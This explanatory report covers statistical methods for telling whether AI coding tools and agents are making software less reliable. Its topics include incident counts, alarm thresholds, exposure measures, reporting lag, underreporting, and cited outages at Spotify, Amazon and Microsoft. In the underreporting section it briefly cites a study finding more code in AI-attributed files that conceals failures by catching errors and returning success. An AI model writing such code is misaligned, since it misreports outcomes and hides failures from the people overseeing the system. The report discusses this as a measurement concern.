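# Detecting early whether AI adoption is degrading system reliability

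## What a warning system has to decide

Software reliability is the extent to which a system keeps working for the people who depend on it. Companies that run online services change their software all the time, and changes are one of the most common causes of failure. A growing share of those changes comes from AI coding tools. Some are assistants that complete a line or write a function on request. Others are AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks such as editing code or operating a service. An organisation that adopts either kind would like to know within weeks whether its systems have begun to fail more often or more badly.

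An organisation's own records can in principle show whether AI adoption is making its systems less reliable. But the effect is hard to detect because failures are fairly rare, their number varies by chance from week to week, and AI tools tend to arrive in the same months as reorganisations and new products. Factories and public-health offices have long had to detect real rises in noisy counts, and most of the methods for this come from them.

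### The path from an edit to an incident

A developer edits a copy of the code and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared version. If automated tests pass and a reviewer approves, the developer merges the change. It later goes out in a deployment, which is a release of changed code or configuration into the system that users rely on. Monitoring software then measures errors and response times, and pages an engineer when they cross a limit. The engineer restores the old version (a rollback) or rushes out a fix. If the problem is serious enough by the company's standards, someone also opens an incident record. In this report, an incident is an unplanned interruption or degradation of a service that the organisation records as such.

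An agent joins this path at the start. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as a loop. A program sends a task description to a language model, and the model's reply contains requests to use tools, for example to search the code, edit a file or run the tests. The program carries out those requests, sometimes after asking a person for permission. It then adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again, until a reply marks the task as complete. Some agents then open the pull request themselves. Most use of AI is still near the start of the path. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew, and 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

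Not every change gets human review. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that the music-streaming company has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority without human involvement. The system predates coding agents, but they now contribute changes to it too. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* reports that one automated upgrade this year passed every check but still failed in production and affected users.

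Evidence of a failure is scattered across alerts in the monitoring system, rollbacks in the deployment log, complaints in the support queue, and the write-up, if there is one, in the incident tracker. These records do not agree, and some failures appear in none of them for a while. According to Singer, media files that Spotify's system could not process would sometimes fail silently, and hours could pass before anyone noticed because no one was paged. The reporting probability is the chance that an incident gets recorded. It can change when AI tools are adopted, so incident tracker counts from before and after adoption may not be comparable.

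### Three questions inside one word

A manager who asks whether "reliability" is getting worse may have any of these in mind:

- Is each change riskier than it was?
- Do users meet more failures per hour?
- Are the failures more serious, or do they last longer?

The usual measure of risk per change is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause an incident or need a rollback or urgent fix. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a Google research programme on software delivery, uses nearly the same measure under the name "change fail rate". Failures per hour is the same incident count divided by hours of service instead of deployments. The divisor is called the exposure, and it determines whether the result measures risk per change or failures over time.

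An invented company makes the difference concrete. Before AI tools it makes 500 deployments a week, and 2% of them cause an incident. Afterwards it makes 800 a week. In case A the share stays at 2%; in case B it rises to 2.6%. To keep the sums simple, each failed deployment causes one incident and nothing else causes any. (All figures for this company, here and later, are approximate.)

| | Before AI tools | Case A | Case B |
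| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployments a week | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Change failure rate | 2% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Incidents a week | 10 | 16 | about 21 |
| Hours of service per incident | about 17 | about 10.5 | about 8 |

In case A, users see 60% more failures even though each change is as safe as before, so the engineers and the users are both right. In case B, the engineers also have reason to worry, because changes have become riskier. Of the 11 or so additional incidents a week, six come from the higher volume at the old failure rate and roughly five from the added risk per change. Volume adjustment separates these two parts.

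The seriousness of incidents can change independently of both. Sixteen incidents of 20 minutes each disturb users for less time in total than ten incidents of 40 minutes, so case A might even be an improvement if the company had also learned to recover faster. DORA therefore tracks the time to recover from a failed deployment separately. Incidents can also become more serious without any change to the software getting riskier. When one of Spotify's data-centre regions fails, the company moves the traffic to another. This kind of event is old and well rehearsed, and users did not notice it until this year. Singer blames a shortage of spare computing capacity, caused by demand for AI across the industry.

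### How far a count moves by itself

Suppose nothing at all changes at the invented company, and it goes on making 500 deployments a week at 2%. It will average 10 incidents a week, but it will seldom get exactly 10. When a large number of independent opportunities each carry a small chance of an event, the count of events follows, very nearly, the Poisson distribution. With a mean of λ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is

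P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

This distribution's variance equals its mean, so its standard deviation, the typical distance of a week's count from the average, is the square root of the mean. If the average is 10 incidents a week, the standard deviation is about 3.2, and roughly 96% of weeks will have between 4 and 16 incidents.

A stable company that averages 10 incidents a week should expect 15 or more in about one week out of twelve, or four times a year. A week with 15 incidents is therefore unremarkable, even though it looks like a 50% jump on a dashboard and someone will probably offer an explanation for it in a meeting. The same noise can also hide a real rise. In case A the true average has risen to 16, but about one week in thirteen will still have 10 incidents or fewer, which looks like a typical week before the rise.

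These figures assume that incidents are independent, but in practice they often cluster. One faulty shared library can break four services in an afternoon. Clustering makes counts vary more than they would if incidents were independent, which is called overdispersion, so the Poisson figures give only a lower bound on the noise.

An increase in severe incidents, the failures executives care about most, takes the longest to detect. These incidents initially follow 0.1% of the company's deployments, so it averages about 6.5 a quarter, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If deployments rise to 800 a week and the share stays the same, the average rises to about 10.4 a quarter. A single quarter's count could easily come from either average.

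### False alarms and late ones

Any alarm rule has to set a threshold despite this random variation. The simplest rule raises an alarm when the number of incidents in a week reaches a set level. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of that happening in any given week, and the average wait for an alarm, in weeks, is one divided by that chance.

| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average wait in case A | Average wait in case B |
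| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 or more | 12 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 18 or more | 70 weeks | 2.9 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 20 or more | 290 weeks | 5.3 weeks | 1.7 weeks |

Raising the threshold lengthens all the waits, which statisticians call average run lengths. It therefore produces fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, the time between a real shift and the signal that reports it. Case A and case B are large shifts, and even the strictest rule in the table catches them within a couple of months. Small shifts can take much longer to detect. If the company stayed at 500 deployments a week and its change failure rate crept from 2% to 2.2%, the average would go from 10 incidents a week to 11, and the threshold of 20 would take about two years to signal. Rules that add up evidence over several weeks can do better, but they too have to trade fewer false alarms against faster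 detection.

The table also uses raw incident counts, so an alarm in case A correctly indicates more failures per hour but wrongly indicates a higher risk per change.

A false alarm wastes engineers' time and makes them more likely to ignore the next one, but waiting for near-certainty also does harm. In case B, the riskier changes add nearly five incidents a week, so waiting another quarter for more data means about 60 more incidents that the company might have prevented. Meanwhile, engineers build new code on top of the doubtful code, which makes it harder to remove.

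How certain a company needs to be before raising an alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If two engineers just spend a morning reading the last fortnight's incident reports, a false alarm every few months does little harm. Taking AI tools away from the whole engineering department should require much more certainty. Much of the apparent conflict between speed and certainty disappears if a company sets several thresholds, with more drastic responses requiring stronger evidence.

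### A shift is not yet a cause

A correct alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. Saying that AI tools caused the rise in incidents is a claim about what would have happened without them, which the incident series alone cannot establish.

Disputed outages show how easily people confuse a reliability problem with a problem caused by AI. In October 2025, a failure of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, spread through the company's cloud platform. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the published cause was a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which operations run) in the automated management of network addresses. No language model had written the faulty code. Anyone monitoring reliability should have detected the outage, but attributing it to AI would have led them to look for the wrong remedy.

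On June 24, 2026, Spotify podcast episodes that normally appear within minutes took hours. Singer attributes the delay to several ordinary problems. A scheduled batch job was competing with new episodes, a recent quality improvement had made each episode need more computing, and a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%. Singer thinks that AI-assisted code is not inherently worse, and that AI has mainly made gaps come to light faster. Spotify has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between worse code and faster discovery of gaps is real. AI can raise the incident count through bad code, a greater volume of changes, or a shortage of computers unrelated to the company's own engineers, and each calls for a different response.

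Fortunately the urgent part of the response can go ahead without an attribution. A rollback works whoever wrote the change.

### When did the AI arrive?

The question has become pressing because AI adoption and the volume of changes have both risen fast. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers in its annual survey who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* found that pull requests per engineer, weighted for complexity, rose 37% in four quarters across roughly 500 organisations. At Spotify, 96% of engineers code with AI and pull requests are 60% more frequent, according to Anthropic's *Coding is no longer the constraint* (2026). The invented company's deployments rose by the same proportion. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*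 (2026) reports a larger rise in a different measure, monthly merged changes. More changes mean more failures even if nothing else gets worse, and people who see the extra failures will ask whether AI is to blame.

A company needs a baseline from before it introduced AI tools to estimate normal variation in reliability. Choosing where the baseline ends is difficult because adoption is gradual. The dates when a company buys licences, when developers start using the tools weekly and when AI writes a substantial share of changes can be many months apart. In the spring 2026 survey behind Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used agents at work but only 37% did so daily. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that adoption among developers is near 100%, while AI has written just over half of the merged code. Measured adoption also depends on how the question is worded.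 Stack Overflow used to ask about AI tools "in your development process" but in 2026 asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work". It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, so Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) had to use a different group of people for that year.

Searching code for traces of AI use also misses some of it. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for signs of coding agents. Configuration and guidance files revealed agents in about 12% of the projects. Including the marks that agents leave in commits, the individual saved changes, raised the estimate to between 22% and 29%. Users can switch those marks off, and ordinary code completion leaves none.

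The date a company chooses to separate "before" from "after" affects what it finds. Suppose the invented company buys licences for everyone in January, half its engineers use the tools weekly by April, and AI-written changes reach half of all deployments only in September. Suppose also that 3.2% of AI-written changes fail, compared with 2% of the rest. By September the overall failure rate is 2.6%, which is case B. But in the month when AI wrote a tenth of the changes, the overall rate was 2.12%. At 500 deployments a week, that is 0.6 additional weekly incidents, too few to detect against a standard deviation of 3.2. A comparison of the months before and after January would count months of almost no effect as "after", and so understate how much the failure rate had risen by September.

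The licence date is still useful because it marks a definite point in time, and the weeks before it are the most likely to be free of AI, apart from engineers who were using personal accounts. For tracking risk per change, the share of AI-written deployments is closer to the mechanism. It is sensible to keep all three series and to label each change when it is deployed, since nobody will be able to reconstruct the labels a year later. Companies that have not yet saved their older records should do so soon. Reock had to give up comparing adopters with non-adopters because more than 90% of the sample used AI.

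## Incident rates when the number of deployments changes

Suppose the invented company plots its weekly incidents against a fixed upper limit. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about 19.5 when the average is 10. In case A, the chance of 20 or more incidents in a week is about 0.19, so the first alarm comes after about five weeks on average, and the chance of a full quarter without an alarm is only 7%.

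Engineers who take that alarm to mean the code has got worse will spend time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Users do experience more failures, though, so the company needs both the incident rate per change and the rate per hour.

### What to divide by

Several exposures are available, and each answers a different question.

| Exposure | Question it answers | What can move the rate with no change in code quality |
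| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployments | How risky is each release? | Bundling more or fewer changes into a release |
| Pull requests | How risky is each merged change? | Larger or smaller pull requests |
| Lines changed | How many failures come with a given amount of code? | Wordier code, mechanical edits |
| Service hours | How often does the service fail? | More releases, more traffic |
| User requests | How likely is a user to meet a failure? | Growth in traffic, the time of day of failures |

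The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. In case A, incidents per service hour rise by 60%, but if user traffic doubled over the same period, incidents per request would fall by 20%. When measuring per request, it is better to count failed requests than incidents, since an outage at four in the morning affects far fewer people than the same outage at noon.

Lines changed is the weakest of the five. Goruslu (2026) rejected it in *Learning from Past Mistakes* for a study of defects at a large software company, where much of the work consisted of modifying or removing existing code. Changing a few lines there could take much more effort than a large mechanical edit. AI tools make the problem worse. If a tool writes twice as many lines for the same feature and the feature fails just as often, incidents per line fall by half.

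Goruslu divided by tasks completed and by hours worked instead, reasoning that a change visible under both is more believable. This is a good check as long as the time per task stays about the same, but AI tools are supposed to change that time. Suppose a task used to take eight hours and now takes five, with 0.4 defects per task in both periods. Defects per hour then rise 60%, from 0.05 to 0.08, even though the work is no worse.

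Deployments are a sensible default divisor for measuring risk per change, mainly because the release system logs every one. But urgent fixes are deployments too, so a week with many incidents also has a larger divisor, which lowers the measured failure rate. If each of the 21 weekly incidents in case B led to three hurried releases, about 62 of the 800 deployments would be repairs, and excluding them would raise the failure rate from 2.6% to 2.8%. The company can avoid this problem by tagging repairs and leaving them out of the divisor, provided it does the same for the baseline.

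### Larger and smaller batches

A deployment can carry one pull request or twenty. If each pull request has a probability p of causing an incident, independently of the others, then a deployment that bundles m of them fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

which for small p is close to m × p. Say the invented company merges 2,000 pull requests a week before AI tools, and each has a 0.5% chance of causing an incident. Releasing them four at a time gives the familiar 500 deployments and 2%. Other batch sizes give very different failure rates for the same code:

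| Pull requests per deployment | Deployments a week | Change failure rate | Incidents a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 500 | 2.0% | about 10 |
| 8 | 250 | 3.9% | about 10 |

A team that halves its batches can therefore report half the change failure rate while its users notice no difference.

Case B could be the same effect in the other direction. If batches grew from four pull requests to slightly more than five, the change failure rate would rise from 2% to 2.6% even though each pull request was as safe as before. If batches stayed at four, the risk per pull request must have risen from 0.5% to about 0.66%. The company can tell these two explanations apart only if it records how many pull requests went into each deployment.

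Measuring incidents per pull request has the same problem, because pull requests also vary in size. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, cites a finding by the analytics firm Faros AI that incidents per pull request rose 242.7% on teams with high AI adoption. Woodruff also says that pull requests made with AI are often several times bigger than a person's would have been. Bigger pull requests would account for some of that rise even if the code were no worse.

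Larger batches can also make a system less reliable, beyond their effect on the arithmetic. The formula assumes that changes fail independently, but in practice they interfere with each other, and a reviewer probably reads a very large change less closely. When a large release fails, engineers also have more possible causes to check. So if AI tools lead a company to ship bigger batches, some of the resulting harm is real. The company can remedy this by making its releases smaller while keeping the tools.

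### When AI itself raises the volume

When one thing seems to affect another, a third quantity may be a confounder or a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If the company launched a new product in January and bought AI licences that month to help build it, the launch would raise the number of deployments for reasons unrelated to the tools. A mediator is a step on the path from cause to outcome. For example, engineers with AI tools finish more changes, so more changes are deployed and more of them fail.

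Deployment volume is usually both a confounder and a way the AI tools cause incidents. Dividing incidents by deployments removes the confounding, as analysts normally want, but it also removes any harm the tools caused by raising the volume. In case A, that is all of the harm, so the tools appear to have had no effect.

Weekly incidents are the number of deployments N multiplied by the failure rate r, so the rise in case B splits into three parts:

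- 300 additional deployments at the old 2% rate: 6 incidents
- the old 500 deployments at 0.6 percentage points of added risk: 3 incidents
- the 300 additional deployments at the same added risk: 1.8 incidents

The last part exists only because volume and risk rose together, and no calculation can determine which of them it belongs to. The earlier split of case B into six and roughly five includes it under risk by convention.

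To separate the effect of the AI tools from that of the product launch, the company has to estimate how many deployments it would have made without AI. Suppose 120 of the 300 additional weekly deployments were due to the new product, which makes the estimate 620 a week. At the old failure rate, 620 deployments would produce 12.4 incidents, so the tools account for 3.6 of the 16 incidents in case A and about 8.4 of the 21 in case B. Comparing raw counts would have attributed 6 incidents to the tools in case A and nearly 11 in case B, while comparing failure rates would have attributed none in case A. The estimate of 620 is the weak point because it can't be observed directly. Data from teams that received the tools later can help to refine it.

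The right figure depends on the decision. An engineering lead deciding whether AI-written changes need stricter review should look at the risk per deployment. An executive deciding whether the whole adoption was worth it should weigh the total number of incidents, including those that come from deploying more often, against the additional features those deployments delivered.

A higher volume of changes can also make each one riskier. Woodruff imagines a team of eight whose members each produce three times as much code, with no more time for review. Reviewing then either becomes most of the job or becomes cursory. Cursory review would raise the failure rate of everything the team ships, including code that people wrote by hand. A comparison of AI-written and hand-written changes from the same week would find no difference, because both would have got worse. Only a comparison with the period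 before the team adopted the tools, or with a team that lacks them, would show the increase.

### Which tasks go to the AI

Many engineers give AI tools the routine jobs first and keep the difficult ones, which distorts comparisons between AI-written and hand-written changes. The following figures cover ten weeks at the invented company, with 8,000 deployments and 160 incidents.

| | AI-written | Written by people |
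| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine changes | 36 of 3,600 failed (1.0%) | 6 of 1,200 failed (0.5%) |
| Difficult changes | 20 of 400 failed (5.0%) | 98 of 2,800 failed (3.5%) |
| All changes | 56 of 4,000 failed (1.4%) | 104 of 4,000 failed (2.6%) |

AI-written changes fail more often than human-written ones on both routine and difficult work, yet they appear almost twice as safe overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. It arises here because 90% of the AI-written changes were routine, compared with 30% of the human-written ones.

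A fairer comparison applies people's failure rates to the AI's tasks. With failure rates of 0.5% on 3,600 tasks and 3.5% on 400, people would have caused 32 incidents. The AI-written changes caused 56, which is 24 more over the ten weeks, or 2.4 a week.

The overall failure rate in this example is 2%, as in case A. Suppose that before AI tools, half the deployments were routine and half difficult, with failure rates of 0.5% and 3.5%, which also average to 2%. Afterwards 60% are routine, so the overall rate should have dropped to 1.7%, or 13.6 incidents a week. It stayed at 2% because both kinds of work had become riskier. A steady change failure rate is therefore weak evidence that reliability hasn't changed if the mix of work has.

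Splitting the data this way leaves few incidents in each group. The people's rate for routine work rests on six incidents, a number that could easily have been three or ten by chance. The grouping also has to use facts that were settled before anyone started the task, such as which service it concerned or whether it touched customer payments. Grouping by lines changed would bring back the mediator problem, because AI tools influence how long a change is.

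### Dating an incident by the change that caused it

Users care about the day a service failed, but to judge whether changes have become riskier, a company needs the day it deployed the change that caused the failure. If it counts incidents by the day of failure, it will attribute some failures caused by last year's changes to tools it adopted this year.

Counting incidents by date of failure makes a sudden jump in risk look like a gradual climb. If 60% of the incidents a change causes appear in the week it is deployed and the rest appear later, then in the first week of case B, new changes produce about 12.5 incidents and older changes produce another 4. The total of about 16.5 is well below the 21 incidents the company will eventually see every week.

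Goruslu's October 2026 study dated defects by origin, assigning each one to the period in which its author committed the faulty code. A company used AI to classify past defects, then sent developers private messages about the mistakes they repeated most. Goruslu compared the three months before the messages began with the three months after, for 19 developers. Defects per task fell from 0.42 to 0.34, and defects per hour worked fell from 0.048 to 0.040. Goruslu calls the result tentative because there was no control group and the company changed its reviews and testing at the same time. The defects were reported in testing or later, and most probably never interrupted a service.

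Dating by commit introduces a bias that the study doesn't list among its limitations, because code from the later period had less time to fail. Suppose the share of defects still undiscovered t months after the commit is e^(−t), which means an average wait of one month. If the company had extracted its records on the day the second period ended, that period would have shown about 31% fewer defects than the first even with no improvement. Goruslu measured a 19% drop. Extracting the records three months later would have reduced the bias to less than 2%.

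The study's figures suggest a cause other than a shortage of time. Defects of the types singled out in the messages fell from 0.22 to 0.14 per task. Subtracting these from the totals shows that all other defects stayed at 0.20 per task, but a shortage of time should have reduced those too. The messages targeted each developer's most frequent recent mistake, and a mistake that is unusually frequent in one quarter tends to be less frequent in the next, whether or not anyone sends a message.

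To find the originating change, engineers can trace the lines that a fix altered back to the commit that introduced them, or they can ask in every incident write-up which change caused the incident. Goruslu concedes that tracing defects through the version history involves inference and is sometimes uncertain, particularly when several errors contributed. Incidents with no originating change, such as a power failure, should be counted in the hourly rate but not in the rate per deployment.

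### Why recent changes look safe

Any company that reviews its latest releases has likewise had too little time to see all the incidents they will cause. If we extend the earlier assumption so that 80% of a change's incidents have appeared after four weeks and 95% after thirteen, the company would observe the following failure rates.

| Time since deployment | Before AI tools (eventually 2%) | Case B (eventually 2.6%) |
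| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 4 weeks | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 13 weeks | 1.9% | 2.5% |

AI tools have made changes 30% riskier, but a manager who compares last week's incident rate of 1.6% with the long-run rate of 2% will conclude that the tools have made changes 20% safer.

The simplest fix is to compare changes at the same age by counting only the incidents that follow within four weeks of deployment, for old and new changes alike. In the table this gives 1.6% against 2.1%, a difference of the right direction and size. But this method requires a four-week wait and misses incidents that take longer to appear. A company that can't wait that long can divide the incidents seen so far by the share that has normally appeared by that age, much as epidemiologists do when case reports arrive late. For last week's changes in case B, 12.5 divided by 0.6 gives the correct 21. But chance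 variation grows by the same factor, to a standard deviation of nearly 6. The method also assumes that AI-written changes fail as quickly as older ones did, which no one can know in the first months.

Some failures take longer to appear than any reasonable waiting period. On 12 November 2026, in a week with several large outages elsewhere, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed worldwide and disrupted parts of other Microsoft 365 services. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers, which handle users' connections. According to Woodruff, Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

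*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the faulty update, released in July, passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. But under heavy load, it made parts of a Windows process wait for the same lock, which only one part could hold at a time, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested mainly on machines with fewer.

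North America then reached its daily peak while some servers were out of service and after traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto the same gateways. Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault in its preliminary report, summarised in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), but to planned maintenance in its final report. As servers froze, the system sent their traffic to the healthy ones, which froze in turn, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. Constantin reports that engineers could not quickly undo the change by the usual methods because it was several months old, so they had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

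This incident counts toward November in the hourly rate and toward July in the rate per deployment. Microsoft says the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect. That is a good reason to choose July, although it could be argued that the maintenance or the Teams traffic caused the incident just as much. The trigger is also worth recording, because a company that sees the same one repeatedly may need more spare capacity.

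A thirteen-week follow-up would have missed the defect in the July update, because the servers failed almost fifteen weeks after the end of July. Time since deployment is a poor measure of exposure to a defect like this. Exposure depended on how often the servers had run at high load, and they did so too rarely in three quiet months to show that the update was safe. A company can reduce the problem by recording the highest load that each important change has met so far. It should also keep a separate count of incidents caused by changes after their follow-up period has ended. For the first year or so, this count will tend to make changes made since the AI tools were adopted look safer than they are, because older changes have had longer to cause incidents.

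## Underreporting and changes in how incidents are recorded

The failure rates so far have assumed that the company records every incident. In practice it sees only the ones that a person or a program writes down:

recorded rate = true rate × reporting probability

Suppose the invented company records 80% of its incidents before it adopts AI tools. Its true change failure rate is 2%, so its records show 1.6%. In case B, the true rate rises to 2.6%. If the share of incidents recorded falls to 61.5% over the same months, the recorded rate stays at 1.6% despite the 30% rise in the true rate. Recorded incidents would grow from 8 a week to about 12.8, in proportion to deployments, so even an analyst who corrects for volume would conclude that the company was in case A.

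It is just as easy to mistake better reporting for a decline in reliability. If the true rate stays at 2% while better monitoring raises the share of incidents reported from 61.5% to 80%, the recorded rate rises by 30%, from 1.23% to 1.6%.

A low but steady reporting probability does much less harm. It multiplies the rates before and after by the same number, which cancels when the company divides one by the other. Detection takes longer, though, because fewer events are recorded. At 800 deployments a week, a company that wants an 80% chance of noticing case B and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about five weeks of data if it records every incident, and more than nine if it records half.

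Some incidents are more likely to be reported than others. Nearly everyone notices when a whole site goes down, but a wrong total on an invoice can go unseen for months. If failures shift towards kinds that are hard to notice, the overall reporting probability can fall even if nobody changes their reporting habits.

### Why AI adoption can move reporting either way

According to Great Circle's *When to declare an incident* (2026), by an incident management consultant, engineers usually know what an incident is but hesitate to declare one because doing so pulls colleagues away from their work, triggers a review with compulsory documents and meetings, and earns no credit in performance assessments. So they wait, or fix the problem quietly. AI tools probably increase this reluctance. In case A, the same staff face 60% more incidents, and an engineer who merged AI-written code after a quick glance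 has one more reason to avoid a review.

Targets make underreporting worse, because people stop declaring incidents when leaders want the number to fall. An executive who has promised that AI tools won't hurt reliability, and who asks about the count every Monday, can cause this unintentionally. Great Circle adds that a rising count can be a healthy sign that staff have become more willing to report. A company therefore can't use the count as an alarm until it measures reporting separately.

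AI agents that repair systems can remove incidents from view. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that maintain a very large cloud network. They resolved 96.6% of incidents in the categories open to them without human help, and the average resolution time for such incidents fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes. Whether such repairs leave a trace depends on the system's design. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in which one agent classifies each incident and judges its priority, and another adds evidence of the repair to the incident record. The incidents stay on record, but far fewer reach a person. A company that counts pages to engineers would see a large improvement even if its equipment failed as often as before. A company that ignores interruptions shorter than ten minutes would leave most of these incidents out of its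 statistics, although its users would be better off.

Automated ticket writing increases reporting because it removes much of the work of recording an incident. But a program may also open two tickets for one failure, or a ticket for a harmless blip, so the recorded rate can exceed the true one. The simple model above does not allow for this, so the company has to merge duplicates and discard false tickets before using it.

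AI-written code may also differ in how visibly it fails. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared the log statements, which record what software is doing, in 4,550 pull requests by agents and 3,276 by people. Agents changed logging less often than people did in 58.4% of the projects, but where both added logs, agents added 30% more per 1,000 lines. Agents also failed to follow 67% of requests to improve logging. It is hard to tell from these results whether monitoring gets better or worse overall.

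*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) looked for code that conceals failure, for example by catching an error and returning a success message anyway. An automatic scanner found 0.435 serious patterns of this type per file in 955 files attributed to AI, compared with 0.242 in 955 files by people. Some of these patterns are deliberate, and Parris did not link them to incidents. If they lead to failures, a larger share of failures will be silent.

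### How much goes missing

Good figures on underreporting in software operations are scarce. Stakeholders at one company that the Great Circle consultant assessed estimated that they captured 75–80% of incidents, which the consultant considers better than most, but they could not see the incidents they missed. NeuBird AI (2026), which sells agents for running production systems, surveyed 1,039 operations staff and managers. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 78% of them had been through at least one incident in which no alert fired. That figure relies on memory and does not show how often incidents occur without an alert.

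*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collects publicly documented failures of AI systems. In 19 of the 36 verifiable cases (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The collection favours cases with documented harm, so this share is not an estimate for ordinary software. The pattern by type is more useful, as all the verifiable infrastructure failures set off the usual error-rate alerts.

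Medicine has better measurements of underreporting because reviewers can go back to patients' records. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, inspectors from the US health department asked hospitals whether their own systems contained harm events that an earlier investigation had identified. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were missing and another 16% were unclear. For 46% of the missing events, staff had not considered the event to be harm.

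Other comparisons in medicine give far lower figures. *Incident reporting systems* cites a Canadian comparison in which the reporting system contained 15% of the incidents found in patients' charts. According to a review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, voluntary reporting finds about 4% as many events as a structured search of charts. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what each study counted as an event.

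Reporting can also change a great deal over time. An earlier HHS OIG study, from 2012, found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events. If the two studies are comparable and patients were harmed equally often in both periods, recorded harm would have grown to between 2.5 and 3.6 times its earlier level, depending on how the unclear cases are counted.

Air traffic control is the closest parallel to a company whose true failure rate and ability to detect failures may both be changing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts an operational error when a controller's actions let two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Recorded errors rose 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to voluntary reporting without punishment and to automatic detection at facilities near airports.

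The transport department's auditors partly disagreed. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) notes that errors also rose 39%, from 353 to 489, at the centres that guide high-altitude traffic, although these centres had used automatic detection for years. Another 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California that a waiver had permitted until the FAA's safety office revoked it.

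At facilities outside both groups, the count rose 42%, from 881 to 1,251. That is barely more than the 39% rise at the centres with long-standing detection, which suggests that better detection explains less of the increase than the FAA thought. The comparison is imperfect because controllers at the centres could presumably file voluntary reports too, and errors near airports may not grow at the same pace as errors at altitude. GAO, the audit office of Congress, also concluded that changes in reporting explained only some of the increase.

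Recorded errors then rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in the year to September 2012, after the FAA changed its reporting system again, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The share of high-risk events fell, as expected if better detection mainly adds minor events. But because the total was 2.3 times as large, the number of high-risk events would have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than 57%.

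Incentives also distorted the counts. DOT Office of Inspector General investigators found in 2005 and again in 2008 that managers at Dallas/Fort Worth had classified controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as "non-events" to keep down the number of recorded controller errors.

### Finding out what the records miss

The company should begin by recording incidents automatically, so that the record doesn't depend on whether someone decides to report them. For example, a program could log an event whenever more than 1% of user requests fail for five minutes in a row. The rule must stay fixed, and the company should also apply it to stored measurements from the baseline. It is best to measure from outside the service, by sending test requests as a user would, because AI-written changes may alter the service's own logs. This record will miss failures in which the system promptly returns a wrong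 answer, but customer complaints and corrections to data can catch some of those.

The next step is to audit deployments that have no incident attached. A purely random sample is inefficient because missed incidents are rare. If 2% of deployments fail and 80% of those failures are reported, engineers would have to examine about 250 deployments to find one missed failure. Hospital reviewers solve the same problem with triggers, which are signs, such as an abnormal laboratory value, that mark a chart for closer reading.

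Suppose the company audits its last quarter before AI tools, which had 6,500 deployments and 104 recorded incidents. Another 400 deployments had a warning sign, such as a burst of errors or a cluster of complaints, but no incident record. Engineers review a random 100 of these and find six real incidents. Scaling up gives 24 missed incidents among the 400, so the reporting probability is 104 / 128, or about 81%. Because the sample contained only six incidents, the 95% range is wide, from 9 to 50 missed incidents, or a reporting probability between 68% and 92%.

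The other 6,000 or so deployments showed no warning sign, and an audit can reveal little about them. If engineers read 100 and find no incidents, the true share could still be as high as 3%, or 180 missed incidents. The 81% figure is therefore best read as an upper bound. The company should repeat the audit in the same way after AI tools arrive, because gaps that stay the same in both periods distort the comparison less.

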